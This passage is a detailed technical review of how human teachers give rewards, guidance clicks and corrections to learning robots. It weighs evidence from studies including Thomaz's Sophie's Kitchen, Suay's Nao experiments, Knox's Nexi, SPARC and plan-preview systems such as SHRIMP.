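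This outperformed the original ratings in their tests when the feedback was good, and the voting version did well across a wide range of teachers. Comparing neighbouring moments removes the effect of slow changes in a teacher's standards, but it makes timing more important. Suppose a teacher raises the rating as the learner approaches a corner, hoping it will turn, and lowers it once it does. The comparison would then favour the straight approach over the turn, and voting would not correct this if many teachers had the same habit. Early ratings could also explain some of the inconsistency that Ji and Chen observed, since the same straight run would get a higher rating when the teacher was hoping for a turn.

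Another line of work uses error-related potentials, which are changes in brain activity that occur when a person notices a mistake and are measured through electrodes on the scalp. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes these signals as automatic and involuntary, and notes that earlier systems typically used them to correct behaviour after the event. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), researchers added such signals to the reward of a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. The arm learned faster than with the task's sparse reward alone.

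An involuntary signal would probably eliminate one kind of anticipatory reward, because a teacher cannot deliberately use it to ask for the bowl. It might not eliminate the kind that responds to what the robot seems about to do. If an observer's brain registers a mistake when the arm has only lined up with an obstacle, the signal is about the next movement, and a system that uses it to correct past behaviour would correct the wrong movement.

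## Does a separate guidance channel help?

People who could click on the object Sophie should use next taught it to bake the cake in about half as many rounds as people who could only send rewards. This result is the main argument for giving a learner a separate guidance channel. It is weaker evidence that early rewards had been slowing the learner down, because a click gives Sophie information that a reward cannot, which would speed up learning even if nobody sent rewards early.

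### A click before the action

The first study led Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) to list three changes to a standard learner, including a channel for guidance as well as feedback. In the version that Thomaz tested for her thesis, the left mouse button still sent rewards, but players could no longer attach them to objects. The right button drew a yellow square, and placing it on an object sent Sophie a guidance message about that object. The instructions paraphrased this message as "Pay attention to this!"

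Each cycle of the learner now had five steps:

1. Sophie waits 1.5 seconds. If the player clicks on an object during the wait, the program stores that object.
2. After a click, Sophie chooses at random among the available actions that involve the object. Without a click, it chooses by Q-value, as before.
3. Sophie carries out the action, and the program pauses briefly so that the player can respond.
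4. The program reads the player's reward.
5. The program updates the Q-value of the action with the ordinary Q-learning rule.

The click affects only the choice in step 2, not the Q-values. In the earlier example, the teacher wanted Sophie to pick up the bowl, and the early reward left the odds at one in seven. If the teacher instead waits until Sophie faces the shelf and then right-clicks on the bowl, Sophie is certain to pick it up, because only one available action involves the bowl. If the teacher then sends +1, the value of picking up the bowl rises from 0 to .3, and the next time Sophie is in that state, it will favour the bowl without any help.

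The teacher still has to send that reward. The program discards each click after one action, so if the teacher clicks and then sends nothing, the bowl's value stays at 0. With the step cost, it drops slightly below 0, and Sophie may try the other objects first in the next round.

How much a click settles depends on the situation. The examples below follow from the rule and from the actions the game allows.

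| Sophie's situation | Available actions | Object the player clicks | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the shelf with empty hands, all five objects on the shelf | 7 | Bowl | Pick up the bowl |
| At the table holding the flour, only the bowl on the table | 4 | Bowl | Use the flour on the bowl |
| At the table holding the flour, only the bowl on the table | 4 | Flour | Use the flour on the bowl, or put it down |
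| At the oven holding the eggs | 3 | Eggs | Put the eggs in the oven |

In the first two rows, the click leaves a single action, so it amounts to action advice. In the third, it only narrows the choice. In the fourth, a player who clicks on the eggs to mean "careful with those" turns a one in three chance of disaster into a certainty, because the yellow square has no negative version.

Players cannot use clicks to request a turn either, since turning involves no object. Ten of the 28 steps in Thomaz's example sequence are turns, so Sophie had to learn much of the task from rewards and chance. A player who wants Sophie to leave the table and fetch the flour might well click on the flour, but Sophie can do nothing with it from the table. Thomaz's pseudocode has no rule for that case.

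It also has no rule for a reward that a player sends during the 1.5-second wait. If the program kept such a reward until it next read one, the reward would count for the action that followed. That would be correct if the player sent the reward early, for that next action, but not if the player sent it late, for the previous one.

### One expert and 28 players

Thomaz first measured how much an ideal teacher's guidance could help. She trained Sophie herself, ten times with guidance and ten times without, on a shortened task that left out the spoon, among other things. She sent one reward after every action in both conditions, and in the guidance condition she also clicked on the right object at every opportunity.

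She then compared 11 people who played the full game with the guidance click with 17 who had only rewards. The averages for both tests were:

| Measure | Expert, rewards only | Expert, with guidance | Players, rewards only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed rounds | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
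| Failed rounds before the first cake | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

Guidance cut the number of actions by 39 per cent for the expert and 55 per cent for the players. For the players, the share of time Sophie spent in useful states also rose from 60 to 72 per cent. Thomaz counted a state as useful if it was on a route to the cake at most a quarter longer than the shortest one.

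All these differences were statistically significant. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which test for a change in one direction only and give half the p-value of the usual two-tailed tests. The differences are also significant at the 5 per cent level on two-tailed tests.

The drop from 28.5 rounds to 14.6 overstates how much faster Sophie learned, however. A round ends in either a failure or a cake, and almost all the failures came before the first cake. The unguided players saw Sophie bake nearly ten cakes before they finished, and the guided players saw about three, so about half of the drop comes from the guided players having fewer successful rounds.

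If players decided for themselves when to stop, as they had in the first experiment, those extra rounds may reflect caution as much as slow learning. The expert's figures don't have this problem, because Sophie baked about two cakes in either condition. For the players, the fairest measure is probably the number of failures before the first cake, which still fell by 41 per cent. Thomaz points out that reducing failures matters most for a physical robot, which may not survive many of them.

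### What produced the gain?

It isn't clear who the unguided players were. Thomaz writes that she solicited "additional people" to play with guidance and compared them with "a second group" who had only feedback. This second group may be the 17 players who succeeded in the first experiment. If so, players were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The groups would also have played slightly different games, because players in the first experiment had object rewards and no 1.5-second wait before each action.

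The unguided group may not have had 17 players. Sophie's actions and states are whole numbers, and 17 whole numbers cannot average 816.44 actions or 124.44 states, the figures in the thesis. Twenty-seven whole numbers can produce every average count in the unguided column, although the significance tests imply 28 players in total, which fits groups of 11 and 17. Thomaz also ran the game online, so some unguided players may have come from there, or the thesis may contain an error. Such an error would not erase a difference as large as the one she found, but it would make the two groups harder to compare.

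The wait could have helped by itself, because it gave players an extra 1.5 seconds per action to look at the kitchen and think. It also meant that sessions with fewer actions were not necessarily shorter. If the unguided players had no such wait, the guided sessions were shorter only if an action and the pause after it took more than about 1.2 seconds.

A guidance click could help for two reasons. Players can use it for hints they would otherwise send through the reward channel, so the learner credits fewer rewards to the wrong action. The learner also gets information about which object to use before it acts, so it spends less time searching. If the first effect explains the benefit, that would confirm that misread rewards do harm. The second would help any learner, including one whose teacher never sends an early reward.

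The bowl example shows how much the second effect could help. Suppose a teacher rewards every action correctly but sends no hints. At the shelf, Sophie can find the bowl only by trying actions and seeing which ones are punished. With seven untried actions, it needs four tries on average, compared with one if the teacher gives a click. After each wrong try, it also needs further actions to get back to the same state.

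Thomaz's test with herself as the expert comes close to this thought experiment. She gave one reward after each action, so her sessions without guidance contained no early rewards for Sophie to misread. Guidance still reduced the number of actions by 39 per cent, and that reduction must have come from the extra information.

The saving was 16 percentage points larger for ordinary players than for the expert. This could be because guidance made their reward channel cleaner, or because it had more room to help them, since the expert taught a shorter task and ordinary players made more mistakes that a click could prevent. The figures fit any mixture of the two effects. A dummy button could separate them. Players would believe that it guided Sophie and put their hints there, but it would send the learner nothing, so any gain would come from the cleaner reward channel.

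### A robot that sorts magnets

Suay and Chernova applied Thomaz's method to a physical robot in 2011, and Suay (2016) describes the experiment in a doctoral thesis. The robot was a Nao, a humanoid made by Aldebaran, seated at a table with a cup on either side. The robot received magnetic objects one at a time. It had to photograph each object, pick it up and drop it in one cup if it was plain or the other if it was patterned. Each hand could reach only one cup, so the robot sometimes had to put the object down and switch hands. Every reward came from the teacher.

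The teacher watched through a webcam and could click on one of five rectangles in the picture: three zones of the table and the robot's two shoulders. A click on an outer zone limited the robot to two of its eleven actions, and a click on the middle zone or a shoulder limited it to five. Suay made sure that no click left only one action, because the teacher would then in effect be demonstrating the task. Suay argues that the robot could then do no better than its teacher and would know little about situations the teacher had not shown it. Sophie's players faced that case at the shelf, where a click on the bowl left only one action.

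Suay also had to change how the robot chose an action when there was no click. In Thomaz's text, Sophie chooses among the actions with the highest values, but in her pseudocode, it chooses at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. Suay first followed the pseudocode, and training took more than 80 minutes even on an easy version of the task. In the final version, the robot took the highest-valued action except for some random choices, which started at 10 per cent of the total and fell to zero.

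To vary the size of the problem, Suay described the same objects to the robot in two ways. In the small version, the program labelled each object as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the large version, it reported four measurements, such as smoothness and area, which gave 6,480 states. These measurements changed slightly with how the object lay on the table, so two similar magnets could look like different things to the robot, which had to learn that they belonged in the same cup.

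Suay was the only teacher and trained the robot three times in each of the four conditions. The first 20 actions all earned a reward, along with a click in the guidance conditions. After that, Suay stepped in only when the robot made a mistake, and then for the next five actions. Training ended when the robot had sorted three objects into each cup alone. The averages were:

| Measure | Small, rewards only | Small, with guidance | Large, rewards only | Large, with guidance |
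|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| Different states visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |
| Minutes of training | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Sum of all rewards | −45 | 17 | −75 | 58 |

Suay concludes that guidance helps more as the state space grows. The training times support this: guidance cut them by 22 per cent in the small version and 44 per cent in the large one. (Suay's text gives 28 per cent for the small version, which does not match the times in the thesis.) But the saving in actions grew only from 39 to 45 per cent, and the saving in states visited fell from 48 to 38 per cent. With three runs per condition and no significance tests, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

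The basic saving is more convincing, because it appears in both versions and on all the measures of effort. It also matters more on a robot than in a game. In the large version, each of the Nao's actions took nearly ten seconds, so a click that prevented one wrong move saved far more time than the 1.5 seconds Sophie spent waiting for it.

Like Thomaz's expert sessions, though, these runs cannot show what happens to early rewards, because Suay followed a fixed script that gave every reward after an action.

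### Thirty-one people and ten minutes

Suay's thesis also includes a study with 31 people, six of whom considered themselves expert roboticists. Each person taught the Nao to clear small crawling toy robots off a table. The Nao could pick up a toy with a magnet, sweep one closer with a brush, or wait. Each person used three teaching methods for ten minutes each, in varying order. One method was to teach Thomaz's learner with rewards and guidance.

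Ten minutes was too short for the people in Suay's study to teach the robot its task with rewards and guidance. Suay divided the robot's view into a grid of 100 states and checked whether the final policy chose the right action in each. The best policy trained with this method was right in only about 22 per cent of them. Many people saw no improvement until the end of the session, and some stopped sending rewards or changed how they used them to get a better response. Suay's team, who knew how the method worked, could teach the task this way in the same time.

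The time each action took explains much of this. A pick-up took about nine seconds, a sweep five and a wait one. A robot that used all three equally often would perform about 120 actions in ten minutes, a third of the number the guided players needed to teach Sophie.

Participants did better at teaching the pick-up and the sweep with Confidence-Based Autonomy, a method in which the robot asks for help when it is unsure and the teacher picks the next action from a list or corrects the last one. Many liked being able to give direct commands. One probable reason they did better is that this learner keeps every action the teacher names as an example and applies it to similar positions. Thomaz's learner uses a click for one choice and then discards it, so only rewards build up over time. The two methods also represented the table differently, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

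The study had no version with rewards alone, so it cannot show whether guidance helped. It does show that, even with guidance, a trial-and-error learner was too slow for beginners who had ten minutes with a real robot.

### Judging the last action or naming the next

A more direct comparison gives one group only feedback and another only guidance. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) did this with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The study used Mountain Car, the task with the car between two hills, where the best policy is simply to push in the direction the car is already moving. The students were told how to solve the task before they began.

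Ten students judged the car's last action. They pressed one key to agree and another to disagree, which added 1 to the car's reward or subtracted 1 from it. The other ten chose the next action, left or right, and the car took it. Both groups had half a second to respond at each step, could do nothing instead, and stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

The students who named the next action gave advice in more than twice as many steps, and in almost twice as large a share of the steps available to them. Their advice was also correct nearly twice as often.

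The difference in accuracy is beyond reasonable doubt (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹), but the differences in effort are less certain. Bignold and colleagues counted results as significant up to a p-value of .1146, citing their small number of participants. That is also the p-value of one of their own results, the students' rating of how well the car followed their advice. At the usual threshold of .05, neither that result nor the difference in the share of steps (p = .11) is significant. The difference in the raw number of steps is significant (p = .037), but the researchers consider that number a poor measure, since a car that learns quickly gives its teacher fewer steps to comment on.

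Unlike the Sophie's Kitchen comparison, this one gave both groups two keys, so a richer vocabulary can't explain why the students who named actions were more accurate. Bignold and colleagues suspect that reaction time explains the difference. If a student presses "right" a step late, the advice is probably still correct, because the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. If a student presses "disagree" a step late, the car may already have switched actions, and the judgement then applies to the new one. The records fit this explanation. People who named actions made most of their mistakes near the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while people who judged actions made mistakes throughout the valley.

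Early rewards would produce similar errors in the data. A student who pressed "agree" to urge the car on to its next move would appear to have misjudged the last one. Bignold and colleagues did not look for such cases, and slow reactions alone could explain the errors. Still, advice about the next action specifies that action, so giving it slightly early or late does little harm in this task. This advantage would shrink in Sophie's Kitchen, where the right action changes at almost every step.

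Bignold and colleagues rely on an earlier simulation of policy shaping and did not themselves compare how fast the two kinds of learner improved. They describe policy shaping as a method where a person recommends actions, but when Cederborg and colleagues tested it with people, the participants labeled past actions as right or wrong. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that naming the next action helps a learner improve faster. The expert tests by Thomaz and Suay are still better evidence for that.

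### Did the hints leave the reward channel?

If people send early rewards only because they have no other way to give instructions, they should stop once they get a guidance channel. None of these studies measured whether they did. Thomaz could not repeat her original count without object rewards. Her comparison measured how guided players' robots performed, but not how many of those players' rewards were still hints.

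Thomaz's learner relies on the assumptions that praise follows most correct actions, that punishment follows most incorrect ones, and that guidance comes before the action it concerns. Suay writes that these assumptions seemed to hold for the 31 people who taught the Nao, and that the method matched their behaviour better than the other two did. This suggests that beginners can keep reward and guidance separate, but Suay did not count exceptions. Nobody taught with rewards alone, so the study can't show whether the guidance channel helped.

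A related experiment concerned encouragement. In the first study, 69.8 per cent of the average player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was mostly doing the wrong thing. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people might be using reward to motivate the robot. The students who judged the car in Mountain Car also gave mostly positive judgements (66 per cent).

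Thomaz and Breazeal later changed the game so that players could reward the robot itself, apparently to give this kind of encouragement a separate outlet. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of their 2008 article *Teachable Robots*, the change evened out the numbers of positive and negative rewards. The summary gives no figures for the size of the effect.

This is the nearest evidence that people will move a message out of the reward channel when they have a better place for it. They might well do the same with hints, especially since some of the surplus praise may have been hints. Players send Sophie a positive reward both to get it to take the bowl and to cheer it up.

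The balance of praise and punishment is a poor measure of what teachers mean, because it also depends on how well the learner is doing. In Suay's robot experiment, the rewards in the large version added up to −75 without guidance and +58 with it. The same person followed the same script both times, and the total rose only because the guided robot made fewer mistakes. Someone comparing only the totals might wrongly conclude that guidance had made the teacher more generous.

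Even a perfect guidance click would not replace every early reward, because the yellow square can direct Sophie towards an object but not away from one. A player who sees Sophie carrying the eggs to the oven can object in advance only by sending a negative reward.

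## What if the learner shows what it is about to do?

A learner could credit an early objection to the right action if it had already chosen its next action and the player knew which one. Researchers have tried three designs like this. In one, Sophie looks at the objects it is considering. In another, a robot says its next move aloud and the teacher judges it. In a third, the learner proposes an action and carries it out unless the teacher picks a different one.

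### Sophie looks before it acts

Thomaz added gaze to an online version of Sophie's Kitchen in which players already had the guidance click. Each cycle then went like this:

1. Sophie finds the available actions whose Q-values lie within a set margin of the highest one.
2. For each of these actions, it looks for one second at the object involved. Turns involve no object, so Sophie skips them.
3. Sophie uses the player's click, if there is one, and then acts and learns as it did without gaze.

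Sophie spends three seconds looking when three objects are equally promising, but a second at most once one action is clearly best. Players can therefore learn from both which objects Sophie looks at and how long it looks, and they wait longest when it has the most options.

More than 75 people played the online game. Thomaz compared players who had the click and saw the gaze with players who had only the click. Judging by her significance tests, this comparison included 53 players. Sophie had up to five options whenever a player clicked. Thomaz called three or more options high uncertainty and three or fewer low uncertainty, so three counted as both. Players who saw the gaze made 48 per cent of their clicks at high uncertainty, compared with 36 per cent for players who didn't, and 79 per cent at low uncertainty, compared with 85 per cent.

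The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because clicks made when Sophie had exactly three options count in both classes. The excess over 100 is the share of those clicks, so the classes can be separated:

| Sophie's options when the player clicked | Share of clicks without gaze | Share of clicks with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Exactly three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

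Gaze thus reduced the share of clicks that came when Sophie had one or two options by 12 percentage points, and half of that went to moments with exactly three. Even with gaze, more than half of the clicks still came when she had at most two options. The tests were again one-tailed. On a two-tailed test, the fall at low uncertainty is still significant at the 5 per cent level, but the rise at high uncertainty narrowly misses it (p ≈ .055).

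Thomaz concludes that players matched their guidance better to what Sophie needed. A simpler explanation is that the gaze gave them more time to click when Sophie had more options, whereas the wait without gaze was always the same length. A control group with equally long waits but no gaze would have distinguished these explanations. Sophie may also need help when its uncertainty is low. If it stands at the shelf and looks only at the spoon when it should take the bowl, the player has good reason to click.

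Gaze didn't help the program match rewards to the right actions, because the program didn't handle a player's reaction to a look separately. Showing the next move could even encourage early rewards by giving players something to react to. Thomaz's comparison covers only the timing of clicks, so it doesn't show whether players sent more early rewards or whether Sophie learned faster.

Thomaz also tested a physical robot, Leonardo. People taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half of the people, the robot used gaze, nods and shrugs to show what it was attending to and when it was confused. For the others, it did only what the task required. With the expressive robot, a person who pointed at the blue button but saw the robot still looking at the red one could name the red one instead. Over the 18 sessions that Thomaz analysed, people teaching the expressive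 robot took 105 seconds on average and the others took 176, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds, and that difference was significant.

However, both versions of Leonardo looked at a button before pressing it. The experiment therefore tested the benefit of showing attention and confusion, and provides little evidence about the benefit of showing the next action.

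### Nexi says its next move aloud

For the robot Nexi, Knox and colleagues gave the teacher's early judgement a place of its own. Nexi could move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or stay. Their 2012 prototype changed basic TAMER, in which the learner predicts the teacher's reward for each action, as follows:

1. While Nexi carries out one action, it says the name of the next one, such as "left".
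2. The teacher has four buttons. Two judge the current or recent action, and two judge the announced one.
3. If the teacher judges the announcement, the learner predicts the state Nexi will be in when the current action ends.
4. It credits the reward to the planned action in that predicted state and adds this example to the same training data as ordinary feedback.

Suppose Nexi is correctly moving forward and says "left", which would take it into a table. The teacher presses the button for negative feedback on announcements. The predicted reward for turning left in the next state falls, and the predicted reward for moving forward doesn't change. In basic TAMER, the same feedback would have lowered the predicted reward for moving forward. Nexi also learns to avoid the table without hitting it, which Knox and colleagues consider the main advantage.

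The design allows for slow reactions by spreading each judgement over recent announcements, just as TAMER spreads feedback over recent actions. With the timings that Knox and colleagues used in 2013 (1.5 seconds for a forward move and a delay of .2 to .8 seconds), a press between .8 and 1.7 seconds after "left" would count entirely against turning left. A press after half a second would be split evenly between "left" and the previous announcement, which named the action now under way. A press between 1.5 and 1.7 seconds would count correctly but come too late to stop the turn. The teacher would therefore have about .7 seconds in which a press would both stop the turn and count only against it.

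The learner also relies on its own prediction of the next state. Nexi's state includes its distance and angle to the trainer, so if the trainer steps aside after the prediction, the learner stores the judgement for a state that never occurred.

This design suits a teacher who wants to approve or reject what the robot intends to do. It helps less when the teacher wants a different action, because a "no" doesn't tell the robot what to do instead. If Sophie announced its moves at the shelf in random order, the teacher would refuse three of them on average before it got to the bowl. That still takes less effort than letting Sophie try them, since a refused action doesn't have to be undone, but the teacher could get the same result with a single guidance click on the bowl.

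Knox and colleagues expected their planned experiments to show a powerful improvement over basic TAMER. A year later, they still described feedback on intended actions as preliminary work, and planned to show Nexi's intentions through its emotional expressions. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have compared training with and without the extra buttons.

The 2013 work contains indirect evidence that teachers need to see what is going on inside the robot. Nearly all the failed training sessions failed because the robot's estimate of the current state or action differed from the trainer's. Most often, the robot had lost track of an object the trainer was moving, and the trainer didn't know it. After Knox and colleagues added an alarm for this, the remaining four behaviours succeeded in consecutive sessions. The alarm was probably not the only reason, because Knox, the only trainer, had also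 gained practice and found a better strategy by then.

*Teaching is a Process* (2026) supports the premise that people judge what a robot seems about to do. It sorts people's descriptions of how they would teach a robot, and defines evaluative feedback as covering "past or (assumed) future behavior". In one example, a person gives positive feedback when the robot turns towards a mess. The robot has not cleaned anything yet, so the praise could be for the turn or for the cleaning the person expects next.

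### The learner proposes and the teacher corrects

*SPARC* (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) removes the reward button. Senft, Baxter and colleagues developed it for robots in therapy with autistic children, where a person often controls the robot behind the scenes and has little attention left for anything else. They wanted the robot to learn from its supervisor and gradually take over.

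Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen to test the method. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Sophie selects the action with the highest Q-value and looks at the object or place it involves.
2. It waits two seconds. The teacher can do nothing, or click on an object or place to choose a different action.
3. Sophie carries out the teacher's action if there is one, and otherwise its own.
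4. The program gives the action a reward of .5 if the teacher chose it and .25 if the teacher let it pass, then updates its Q-value. An action that the teacher replaced gets no reward and no punishment.

Back at the shelf, Sophie looks at the spoon and the teacher clicks on the bowl. With Thomaz's learning rate of .3 and all values starting at 0, the value of picking up the bowl rises to .3 × .5 = .15, and the spoon's stays at 0. The next time Sophie is in this state, it proposes the bowl. The teacher does nothing, and the bowl's value rises to about .21. In SPARC, the click also counts as the reward, so the teacher doesn't have to send a separate one.

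The teacher cannot mistime a reward, because the program sends it for the action that the teacher and learner have just agreed on. A click in SPARC also covers turning, unlike a click in Thomaz's system. The teacher has no plain veto and can stop an action only by choosing another one.

### Forty people teach Sophie both ways

Senft and colleagues compared SPARC with their own version of Thomaz's method. That version had the reward slider, the guidance click and Sophie's gaze at several objects, and Sophie tried to undo an action after a negative reward. Forty people used both methods, three sessions each, and half started with SPARC. Most knew little about machine learning, with an average rating of 1.8 out of 5. They could teach for up to 25 minutes per session. Sophie then tried once to bake the cake alone, and Senft and colleagues scored it by how many of six key steps it completed.

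SPARC did better in every comparison. Only 12.5 per cent of participants taught the whole task with Thomaz's method, while 79 of the 120 sessions with SPARC ended in a cake. The table gives median teaching times, average workload ratings (from questions about things like mental effort and frustration) and the averages for one of the researchers, who taught five times with each method using the best possible strategy.

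| Measure | Thomaz's method | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of teaching in sessions 1, 2 and 3, method used first | 16.3, 7.4, 6.2 | 9.0, 3.6, 2.5 |
| Minutes of teaching in sessions 1, 2 and 3, method used second | 9.4, 5.2, 3.0 | 4.0, 2.5, 1.5 |
| Workload, method used first | 12.9 | 8.95 |
| Workload, method used second | 13.9 | 7.44 |
| Expert's minutes of teaching | 4.5 | .6 |
| Expert's failed rounds | 3.2 | 0 |

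Participants also had fewer failed rounds with SPARC. By their last session with it, more than half of each group taught the task without a failure. The expert could not avoid failures with Thomaz's method, because it doesn't let players stop Sophie from acting. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred the SPARC robot, and half of all participants gave reasons related to control. Ten thought Thomaz's version was more natural, some because Sophie seemed to think for itself.

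These differences are large, but the methods themselves vary in at least three ways. SPARC shows a single intended action, lets the teacher choose any action, and gives the rewards automatically. We can't tell from the study how much each contributed, but Senft and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the automatic rewards. They think participants failed with Thomaz's method mainly because they did not reward correct actions consistently.

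Senft and colleagues' learning rule made consistency matter more than it had for Thomaz. It used the best value in the current state instead of the next one, so the value of a finished cake could not spread back to earlier steps. They did this so that any learning would come from the teacher alone, and expected ordinary Q-learning to do better. They also had Sophie always take the highest-valued action, because Thomaz had not published the settings for her random choices. Nearly everyone succeeded in Thomaz's study, and Senft and colleagues attribute the gap between her results and theirs to her players' greater knowledge of machine learning. The altered rule could also explain part of the gap, so SPARC's advantage over Thomaz's original learner is probably smaller than these figures suggest, though it is hard to believe that it would vanish.

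Senft and colleagues also did not report how many of the rewards in Thomaz's version were early. The experiment is good evidence that a propose-and-correct interface works well for teaching this task, but it does not show how much misread rewards had harmed learning.

Later work used SPARC outside the simulator. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) had a robot learn social behaviour from a person who supervised it on the spot. The news site Inverse described the robot as a classroom assistant and reported that it behaved safely and learned quickly but fell short of a few expectations.

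### Waiting, watching and staying silent

Sophie's two-second wait is tolerable in a game, where it adds nearly a minute to the 28-step cake sequence if the teacher never steps in. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds, like the TurtleBot trained with COACH, can't wait two seconds before each one, so it would have to announce something larger than a single action.

A robot can also reveal its goal while it moves. Roboticists call a movement *legible* if an observer can tell early on where the robot is going. The shortest paths to two neighbouring holes may look the same for most of the way, so a legible path swings out towards its own target. The robot travels farther but doesn't have to pause.

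The teacher has to keep watching. In SPARC, a teacher who looks away for two seconds approves whatever Sophie does, and the program rewards it. Senft and colleagues saw Sophie get stuck turning left and right this way until the teacher intervened, so silence can cause the same kind of loop that praise causes in a Q-learner. As the learner improves, the teacher can relax a little. In the study, 37.5 per cent of participants let Sophie bake a whole cake without any command before they declared the learner ready.

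The bigger worry is that silence may not mean approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards a different target at any time. The arm's own plan was right in 75 per cent of attempts for half of the people and 25 per cent for the rest. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poor robot (p < .0001) and to make unnecessary ones to the good robot (p = .017), the opposite of what the researchers expected.

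If SPARC's teachers behave the same way, they will approve the most mistakes at the start of training, when the learner is at its worst and each approval does the most harm. The settings differ, since pushing an arm takes more effort than clicking, and Wang's robot followed fixed plans although people believed it was learning. Still, a learner that treats silence as weak approval, as SPARC does with its smaller reward, should probably give silence even less weight until the learner has a record of success.

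The timing of a correction may itself be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses it as a clue to the person's goal, with data from 120 people who made 3,585 corrections over 7,435 episodes. Some corrections came early in the movement and some late. Like an early "no", an early correction is a judgement of where the robot seems to be heading, but the push also shows the robot where to go instead.

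### Plans longer than one step

Some of Senft's participants clicked on objects that Sophie needed two actions to reach, wrongly assuming that it could plan the way there. People evidently think in goals as well as single actions, so a learner that shows only its next action may not show everything the teacher wants to judge.

Showing a longer plan creates another version of the credit problem. Suppose Sophie announces all 28 steps for making the cake, with one mistake in the middle, and the teacher sends −1. If the learner shares the blame equally, it also lowers the value of the 27 correct steps. Knox and colleagues suggested that each step's share should depend on how much it contributed to the announcement the teacher saw, but they did not build this. Alternatively, the teacher could point to the faulty step.

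Several recent robot systems show people a plan they can inspect before the robot moves. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a person types a request such as clearing the table, and a language model turns it into a sequence of actions for a two-armed robot. The person plays the sequence in a physics simulation, step by step if necessary, and can then rewrite the request, reorder the steps or change details such as where an object should go. The robot carries out the plan only after this review.

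Thirty-five people each did one kitchen task with three versions of the system. Compared with a version that hid the plan, the full version gave people a stronger sense of control (3.50 against 3.15 on the researchers' scale) and made the robot seem more transparent (4.77 against 4.34). Showing the main steps without letting people edit them was not significantly better than hiding the plan, so being able to change the plan seems to matter as much as seeing it.

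The full version took more effort to use. People rated its workload at 37.9, against 29.9 for the version with a plan they could not edit, and revised their plans about seven times instead of four. The difference in workload was significant only for the easiest task, where the extra controls may have gotten in the way. Neither task success nor usability differed significantly between versions. SPARC, by comparison, both improved results and reduced workload, but its teachers considered only one proposed action at a time.

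Words are a less precise way to correct a plan. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people used ordinary language to change a robot's plan for cleaning a tray before the robot started. All of them got a working plan, after 2.4 rounds on average, but in 4 of 24 requests the language model left out part of what they wanted or added changes they had not asked for.

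In *MolmoAct* (2025), the robot's model draws its planned path, and a person can replace it with a sketch. The researchers told the robot to pick up "the bowl" when there was more than one, then tried to redirect it after the model had drawn a path to one of them. Sketching a new path succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 33 percentage points more often than correcting the robot in words. The sketch makes clear which bowl the person means, as a click does in Sophie's Kitchen.

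Operators of humanoid robots use previews for safety. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a preview that shows the planned movement as a transparent copy of the robot, which can turn from blue to red if a pose is out of reach. The system's developers had used previews in a competition where a single fall would have meant losing.

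In these systems, a correction changes only the current plan. SHRIMP's language model does not learn from the edits, and six participants complained that similar requests produced different plans. A learner could use these edits, because each one shows which step to replace and what to do instead. Unedited steps are harder to interpret. SPARC would reward them all as approved, but in a 28-step plan, the teacher may not have looked at most of them.

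## Can a learner tell guidance from feedback in a single channel?

A teacher who has only a reward slider still gives clues about what each reward means. A designer can write a fixed rule for reading those clues, or the learner can work out the teacher's habits from how the signals fit together. Thomaz tested a fixed rule with real players, and it helped. Methods that infer what the signals mean have mostly been tested on simulated teachers or recorded signals, and most assume they already know which action a signal is about.

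### A strong "no" reverses the last action

Thomaz argues that a positive reward has one clear meaning, that the last action was good, while a negative reward means both that the last action was bad and that the learner is now in a bad situation that its next actions should correct. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, also treats negative feedback as about both past and future actions. An ordinary Q-learner uses only the information about the past action.

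Thomaz's rule, which she called undo, lets the teacher's "no" affect the choice of the next action as well. Each cycle of the changed learner works like this:

1. If the last reward was below −.25 and Sophie can reverse the last action, Sophie reverses it.
2. Otherwise, Sophie chooses by Q-value, as before.
3. Sophie carries out the action, and the program pauses so that the player can respond.
4. The program reads the reward and updates the Q-value in the usual way.

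Sophie reverses a turn by turning back and picking up an object by putting it down. It can't reverse using one object on another, so flour in the bowl stays there.

The undo rule works well for early warnings. When Sophie turns to the oven with the eggs and the teacher sends −1 as a warning, a standard learner might still put the eggs in next. With undo, Sophie turns away at once, which is the right response whether the teacher was criticising the turn or warning about the next step.

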